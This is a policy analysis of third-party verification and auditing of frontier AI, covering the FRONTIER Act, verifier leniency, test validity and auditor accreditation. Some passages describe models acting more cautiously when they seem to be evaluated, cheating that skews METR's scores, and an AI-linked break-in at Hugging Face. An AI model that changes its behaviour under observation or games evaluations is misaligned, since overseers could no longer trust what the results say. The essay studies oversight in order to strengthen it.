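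Fathom, a philanthropically funded American non-profit, has proposed a plan for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* divides the work so that a company builds the system, a licensed verifier tests it, and the government sets the standard. In the basic version, AI companies join voluntarily. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop, lists possible benefits for companies that join: an advantage with customers, access to insurance, and some protection from lawsuits. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries.

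Legal protection gives a company a strong reason to join a voluntary scheme. But a person harmed by a verified system may lose the right to compensation because the verifier made a mistake. Protection also weakens the developer's reason to be more careful than the verifier demands. Fathom itself no longer wants participation to be voluntary where the risks are catastrophic, but would keep it voluntary for lesser harms to people and property.

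*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), an opinion piece co-written by the chief executive of Fathom, argues for compulsory verification. Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents from the companies involved, and that Anthropic found its own only when it went back through old records. They also expect that insurers would start to cover frontier AI if they had an outside assessment to rely on. They draw a comparison with Boeing, which could not decide alone whether a faulty aircraft was ready to fly. This is less reassuring than they intend, since Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX.

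The market for verifiers barely exists yet. Participants in Fathom's workshop said industry demand was weak and investors were reluctant to fund verifiers. A legal requirement would create demand, and two bills by the same two sponsors would impose one.

### The June draft

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a verifier licensed by CAISI, the government centre that already tests some models.

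An applicant for a licence would submit a plan of its tests and methods. CAISI could approve it only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. CAISI would also have to revoke a licence for reasons including that the verifier's methods had become obsolete or that a model it had passed turned out to be unsafe. That last ground comes closest to Clark and Hadfield's idea, because CAISI would be judging verifiers by their results. The draft's provisions would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

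### The FRONTIER Act

The two sponsors turned part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The details below come from the July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), on Trahan's office website.

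The July bill has two kinds of outside examination, which ask different questions.

| | Compliance audit | Licensed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need it | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | "Very large": over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent |
| The question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Is the framework good enough, and do the precautions work? |
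| Who chooses the examiner | The developer | The developer, from licensed verifiers |
| Who licenses it | Nobody, but the auditor must show competence | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department |
| What it may see | Everything reasonably necessary, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking | The same, with security rules that the developer must keep narrow |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
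| Who gets the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to officials | The under secretary and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy |

OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in before anyone else read it. Under the July bill, simultaneous delivery would prevent a developer from editing a verifier's report before the government saw it, and officials could challenge redactions in the public copy. The verifier would also have to describe any limits on its access. Both examinations cover models that a company uses only internally, which outside testers currently tend to miss.

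After an ordinary bad finding, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about the verifier's recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this was enough, and the under secretary would receive both the summary and the opinion. Developers that failed to take part would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. But the July text does not clearly require a developer to follow the recommendations, so a company could file every document on time and keep using precautions that its verifier had called inadequate.

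The government could step in only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". The verifier would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Each violation of the order could cost up to $10 million per day.

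The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The damage at Hugging Face was far below this threshold. Developers would have to report a similar loss of control within 72 hours, but the Secretary could not suspend a model over it without finding that something much worse was about to happen.

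### Would verifiers compete on leniency?

Verifiers that compete for clients may attract them by being lenient, as some notified bodies and credit rating agencies seem to have done. Supporters of licensed verification are aware of this objection. According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy proposal in June called for pooled funding and for safeguards against developers who shop for a lenient evaluator.

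The July bill would require verifiers to hold a licence, which the under secretary can revoke, and to sign a statement that they have no conflicts of interest. The under secretary may order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry in practice. But the developer would still pick its verifier, and the bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts and funding to later regulation.

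These protections may be too weak, judging by the arithmetic in the section on who pays the examiner. Very few companies are big enough to need a licensed verifier, so each would be a highly valuable client. Extra assessments could make leniency risky, as random rechecks did in Gujarat, but the bill sets no minimum number.

The bill also limits the liability of careless verifiers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. They could not sue a verifier that had followed the rules. There is a reasonable argument for this protection, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier and few firms would accept the work without it. But it leaves the loss of the licence as almost the only penalty for carelessness. The immunity does not cover developers, so it is not the legal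 protection that Fathom's workshop had in mind.

Regulatory markets are supposed to solve the problem by judging verifiers on outcomes. That could work for drones, where a lenient verifier's clients would soon have more accidents than other verifiers' clients. Catastrophes are too rare for this, because a lenient verifier could go years without one, and by the time its record looked bad, the harm would already have happened.

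The outcome is also vague. The July bill accepts precautions if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, and a developer would have a strong incentive to choose the more optimistic one. Better measurements would help, but CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that designing evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains very difficult.

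Fathom accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification, and it leaves open whether there should be one verifier or many.

### State laws and a very small office

The federal bills have met as much opposition over their treatment of state laws as over their treatment of verifiers. The June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought this provision, as written, made it worse than nothing.

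The narrower July bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and its summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to these limits on states and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. The June draft had protected employees who reported violations. Transformer reports that the November revision would not override stronger state laws, which seems to meet the first objection and would presumably let Illinois keep its audits.

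Another criticism concerns the office that would license the verifiers, since a licence means little unless that office can tell good verifiers from bad ones. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that the July bill creates the under secretary's post in a single line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks and for verifiers. The June draft, by contrast, authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts above normal government rates, according to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft) Section-by-Section Summary*.

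### Bills that give the state more of the work

Two other proposals in Congress rely less on private verifiers. Transformer reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model, much as the FAA does for new aircraft designs. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, similar to the NRC's resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, even though the technology changes within weeks.

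Both proposals and the revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who has to act first. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need government approval before releasing a model, while under the FRONTIER Act's July text it could release one unless the government found an imminent danger.

Senate negotiators were working on another draft bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. In California, a November 2026 report proposed independent monitors and an emergency shutdown.

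The small number of frontier developers is an argument for direct government testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five developers, a government-run programme could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. A government tester does not risk losing clients, and it has less need for competition. Regulatory markets depend on competing verifiers, but so few developers would hardly provide enough work for many of them.

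The institute also notes the main difficulty with a required government review, which works only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If CAISI fell behind, officials would have to delay models or approve them without adequate review. The EU faced a similar choice when notified bodies could not keep up with its stricter rules for medical devices, and it postponed the rules.

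## Which arrangements would work for frontier AI?

None of the older arrangements would work unchanged for frontier AI. Each depended on something besides the examiner, such as an insurer with money at stake or a regulator that could close a plant, and AI lacks most of these supports. A law could supply some of them within a few years, but others need research, above all into how to measure reliably how dangerous a model is.

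*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories of the White House accord agreed in early December to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor could start work a month before those standards are set. The pledges are voluntary and give no date for finishing an audit.

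### What each arrangement needs

| Arrangement | What made it work | Does frontier AI have it? | Could AI get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear peer review | Shared damage: one plant's accident threatened every owner | Partly: politicians may punish the whole industry, but customers can move to a rival | Hard to create on purpose, because it depends on how voters and customers react |
| Nuclear peer review | An insurer able to price bad practice | Mostly no: insurers have few past losses to calculate from | Probably for everyday losses, but not for catastrophes |
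| Delegation in aviation | A regulator able to check its delegates | Not in the US, where CAISI cannot block a release; the EU has had the powers only since August | Yes, with a law and years of recruiting |
| Device certification | A settled standard | No: experts disagree about what to measure and how | Slowly, because it needs research |
| Device certification | Enough competent certifiers | No: the field consists mostly of small organisations | Slowly, because many of the experts work for developers |
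| Crash ratings | A repeatable public test | Partly: anyone can rerun a published test, but developers can train models on it | Partly: secret questions prevent this, but outsiders cannot check them |
| Self-regulation in finance | Compulsory membership under a public authority | No: SAFA would be voluntary and unsupervised | Yes, by law, though brokers' lawsuits show that courts may limit its powers |

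It is debatable whether AI companies share the damage from one another's accidents. Brundage and colleagues think they do, and point to the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, after which consumers distrusted other companies' products for years. The White House accord also applied to companies with no known part in the summer's hacking incidents. But a business that stops trusting one developer can often switch to another quickly, so a rival may gain from an accident, as the surviving audit firms gained from Arthur Andersen's collapse. AI companies probably share political damage more than commercial damage. Shared political damage may be enough to make them write rules together, but it is a weak reason to let competitors inspect them.

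Insurance has a narrower role than its supporters sometimes suggest. An insurer can learn to price a coding agent that deletes a customer's files, because this will happen often enough to produce figures. It cannot do the same for a disaster that has never happened. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mainly with the risks of using AI in business, and less with the risks of developing frontier models. Some insurers are already moving to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, while others sell special cover. (Even the nuclear industry's mutual insurer covers damage to its members' plants, not to their neighbours.)

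If any law required examiners, the shortage of them would soon cause trouble. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and speakers at an event reported in Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* called the field "dramatically under-resourced". If Congress made certification compulsory next year, developers could face queues like those medical device makers faced in Europe.

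Once a model is on sale, an evaluator can buy access under an ordinary customer's name, much as IIHS buys cars from dealers. This could show whether the public gets the same model that the developer submitted for testing. IIHS also checks how well its ratings predict harm by comparing them with records of road deaths, but AI evaluators could not do the same because nobody keeps comparable records for AI.

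### Why a score is hard to interpret

CDT notes that people disagree about which AI risks matter and how they might arise, so it is often unclear what a test should measure. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, point out that tests stop being useful once every leading model scores near the top, and that published results often leave out how uncertain they are.

A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers claim. For example, a written exam in virology measures knowledge, but a high score does not prove that a model could guide an amateur through laboratory work. A test has ecological validity if its conditions resemble real use. A single scoring decision can also change results substantially. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted cheating.

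Results also depend on the tools and budget around the model. A model with a web browser, programming tools and software to organise its work may complete a task that it fails without them. The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network in 2 per cent of attempts. An evaluator has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once in ten attempts, and an 87 per cent chance in a hundred. A criminal with a large budget might run thousands. The evaluator who stopped at ten could honestly report no successful attacks, and a reader could easily conclude that the model can't break in.

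Car crash tests have a similar problem in principle, since a test at 40 miles an hour is weak evidence of what would happen at 70. But road speeds have practical limits, while the tools used with a model improve every few months. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to have enough computing power for repeated runs, and access to versions without safety guardrails, which show roughly the worst that could happen if the guardrails failed. Evaluators could also report the tools they used and the number of attempts they made beside every score, so that readers would know how thoroughly they had looked, even though the test would still be incomplete.

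### Models that change and models that recognise tests

A developer can alter a model, its instructions or its safeguards after an evaluator has finished. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would examine slow-moving things like management and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, such as how the model responds through its API.

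Each audit conclusion would also list the conditions it depends on, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards. If one of these changed, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level of confidence until an auditor had looked again. In aviation, a company must similarly seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements. For AI, nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to require a new review. If every small update triggers one, auditors will never finish, but if only major releases do, a company could change a model substantially through many small updates.

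An AI model can pick up clues about its situation without anyone designing it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the differences were small on average, but that the models reasoned longer and more critically, and answered more cautiously, when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. Evaluators often resemble those users, so they may see a somewhat more careful model than the public does.

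Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes included explicit recognition of the person, but newer models' reasoning does not. The newer models' behaviour still changed, so evaluators can no longer rely on the reasoning to explain why. Steinhardt said the field did not really know how to solve this.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what a model does when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Engineers caught Volkswagen in roughly this way, by measuring its cars on the road. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, which favours using both methods. Samples of ordinary use can show whether behaviour in tests is typical, but auditors need deliberate tests to look for a dangerous ability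 that nobody has used yet.

Evaluators can guard against memorised answers by asking developers to promise not to keep test questions or train on them. They can also hide distinctive markers in the questions, then look for signs of them in later models. Neither step prevents a model from recognising an unfamiliar test by its style.

### Internal use, secrets and scarce experts

Testing a model shortly before release is too late to prevent harm it does during internal use, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Reviews triggered by training runs or by the start of internal use would help. They would also cover developers with little interest in selling their models, whom Brundage and colleagues give as one reason why pressure from customers cannot be enough.

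Evaluators can protect dangerous findings by working at the developer's offices on secured computers, and by splitting the work so that only a few people see the most sensitive material. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean teams" to study each other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues add that the developer should be unable to watch or influence the tests. Secure access solves much of the problem of getting information to evaluators, but does less to settle what they may tell everyone else.

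On 12 September, Dario Amodei offered to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and a right to publish. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. This offer is stronger than METR's terms at OpenAI, but Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An outside arbitrator could settle disputes about redactions, which would address much of her concern.

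Edwards and Chiodo also fear that evaluators who have a desk in the developer's office and are invited to Friday drinks would come to see the staff as friends. The NRC runs the same risk with its resident inspectors and limits how long they stay at one plant. AI evaluators could rotate too, if there were enough of them. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and many of the people who could fill those positions work for developers or own shares in them.

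Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors. They also discuss a rule from other professions that treats a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. The rule would be very hard to apply to frontier AI, because an auditor that worked only for five developers of equal size would get 20 per cent of its fees from each.

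### One release under four arrangements

An invented case shows how these obstacles combine. A developer finishes training a model in March, and its staff start using it immediately. In April its engineers add new software tools. The model can now break into a hospital's network in 2 per cent of attempts, but only with these tools. Nobody knows this yet, and the company plans to release the model on 1 June.

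The table is based on a peer body with no regulator backing it, a delegated unit like Boeing's, a licensed verifier under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and a government office whose approval the developer needs.

| | Peer inspectors | Delegated in-house unit | Licensed verifier | Government evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs the test? | The developers' joint body | The company, within the regulator's rules | The verifier | The government, with help from its intelligence agencies |
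| Who runs it? | Staff on loan from rival developers | Company employees who act for the regulator | The verifier | Government staff |
| Who checks the tester? | The joint body itself | The regulator | The under secretary in the Commerce Department | Congress, its auditors and the courts |
| Who pays? | All the developers, through dues | The company | The developer, unless later rules change this | Taxpayers |
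| Who sees the report? | The developer and the joint body | The company and the regulator | The developer and the under secretary; the public sees a redacted copy | Officials and the developer; some of it is classified |
| Who can stop the release? | Only the developer | The regulator | The Secretary of Commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk | The government |
| Where would it most likely fail? | Rivals get too little access, or the developer ignores them | The regulator does not hear about the new tools | The developer picks a verifier that does not look very hard | The office has too few staff to test the model properly |

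**Peer inspectors** would know what to ask, because they add tools to their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic have set a small precedent by assessing each other's systems. But a developer would be reluctant to show its newest tools to a competitor weeks before a launch, and might suspect the competitor of wanting a delay. If the inspectors found the hospital attack anyway, they could only send the developer a letter of criticism. INPO sent one to the owners of Peach Bottom, and little changed there until the NRC closed the plant.

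**An in-house unit** could study the model from March without access problems, and would probably be the first to know about the April tools. But the regulator might approve a test plan in March and never learn that the model has changed, as happened with MCAS. Unit members would have to report the change while their employer was preparing for 1 June. The regulator would also need its own engineers who understood why new tools mattered, and the United States currently has no AI regulator to employ them.

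Even if everyone is honest, **a licensed verifier** could miss the hospital attack. If one verifier offers to run ten attempts and another a hundred, the developer has several reasons to prefer the smaller test, which is cheaper and faster and has an 82 per cent chance of finding nothing. Even if the verifier runs a hundred attempts and finds the attack, the Secretary can act only if it amounts to an imminent catastrophic risk. An attack that works one time in fifty might not meet that standard, and the developer could then legally release the model.

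**A government evaluator** has the power to stop the release and could use secret knowledge of how real attackers work. Its month of voluntary access under the June executive order would start on 2 May, by which time the engineers would have added the tools, but staff would already have been using the model for weeks. If several developers released models in the same month, a small office might have time for only ten attempts too.

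Government evaluation can also be hard for the public to judge. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump in September to publish the administration's confidential framework for the voluntary reviews. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because this keeps any single institution from controlling all oversight of AI. An administration that could hold up a release might use that power to favour some companies over others.

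The government could remove the worst weakness of the licensed verifier by assigning the verifier, setting a minimum number of attempts, and having a second team repeat some of the tests, much as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. With so few developers, this would not take a large bureaucracy. The arrangement would still need a lower threshold for action than the July bill sets, and enough verifiers to assign.

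### Who would accredit the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors. The basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. People could then qualify in specialities such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). An organisation could earn accreditation through its qualified staff and quality controls. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work. The programme could also train university researchers, who already have many of the skills and are less likely to have a stake in a developer.

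They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit would set standards for auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards, but it could pay its staff more than government salaries because it would have to compete with AI companies for them. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether both reached the same conclusion.

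The SEC's replacement of nearly the whole PCAOB board in January 2026 shows how quickly one administration can change such a body. As a safeguard, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, and seating many people from outside the AI and auditing industries. This might protect the body from any one government. But it is hard to imagine Congress giving foreign governments a say over who may audit American companies, and without its support, the body would have little power in the country where most of the developers are.

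Because a new law could take years, they suggest that companies, insurers and philanthropists pay in the meantime for public reports, at least quarterly, on the quality of audits. The reports could include how often two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That figure would be useful before anyone makes audits compulsory, because if competent auditors often disagree, a certificate would reflect the choice of auditor more than the model.

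The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, already publishes a private standard for evaluators, AEF-1, which requires them to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on results. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard leaves large gaps. By his account, its employment rules don't cover recent jobs at a developer, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose if a developer's competitor owns part of it, but the standard does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors to evaluators may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

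The forum could close most of these gaps with stricter rules, but those rules would exclude some of the few qualified people. Bak-Coleman also raises the familiar problem of future access, which is harder to fix because a code of conduct among evaluators cannot guarantee access. Developers would have to promise it, or a law would have to require it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* calls for a single independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that safety claims no longer rest on tests by the company or a vendor it selected. This would help the small organisations that, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, are at risk of depending financially on the companies they evaluate. But evaluators would then depend on the clearinghouse for both their income and their right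 to work, so its board would matter a great deal. In Europe, Lisa Soder of the policy institute interface wants the AI Office and member states to support a market for outside assessment through competitions and grants, and to consider expanding governments' own testing bodies.

Accountants have moved first in the market for ordinary business AI. Desai describes a joint service from their American professional body and AIUC, a company that works on insurance for AI. It combines an established examination of how a company protects data with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. These tests improve on a yearly certificate, but they are for businesses that sell or use AI agents and would not reveal much about a frontier developer's unreleased model.

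Accreditation does not create customers either. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that demand for independent assurance falls short of its value, and that assurers often struggle to get the access they need. The December pledges will create some demand, but the companies can decide what kind of assessment to buy. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says one purpose of outside assessment is to add expertise or staff to a developer's own testing. This work is useful but does not check the developer's conclusions, and a company could hire a firm to do it and call that firm its auditor.

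### Objections to borrowing at all

Older industries mostly learned what to check from accidents. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States required approval of medicines before sale only after one killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that it tightened aviation standards after a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They hope AI can have strong oversight without a catastrophe first. A sceptic could reply that without those accidents, nobody knows which rules matter, so an institution copied from older industries may spend its time on the wrong ones. Near misses are a partial substitute for accidents. There were several in the summer of 2026, and testers learned from them, for example, that they need to watch agents live. But an industry learns from near misses only if somebody can investigate them properly, and METR could not examine whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate.

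Another objection is that a weak audit may be worse than none, because people trust it. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap" between the public, who think an audit rules out fraud, and the profession, which promises much less. CDT lists eight factors it considers necessary for third-party assessment to work, and warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

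Standards for AI are also hard to keep current, because standards bodies often take years to revise them, while a model's abilities can change within months. Once a score decides whether a company passes, its engineers have a reason to improve the score instead of what it was supposed to measure. Brundage and colleagues would keep the standard's goals broad and let the methods change often. This is sensible, but it gives auditors more discretion, and a developer that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one.

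Penetration testing may be a better model for some safety evaluations than product certification. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems by any route they can find, then fix the weaknesses and invite them back. The testers do not follow a fixed list of checks that a company could prepare for. The method suits products that change often and fail in unexpected ways, but it does not produce a clear pass. Testers who find nothing may have lacked skill or time, so a regulator basing a licence on their work would have to decide how much searching is enough.
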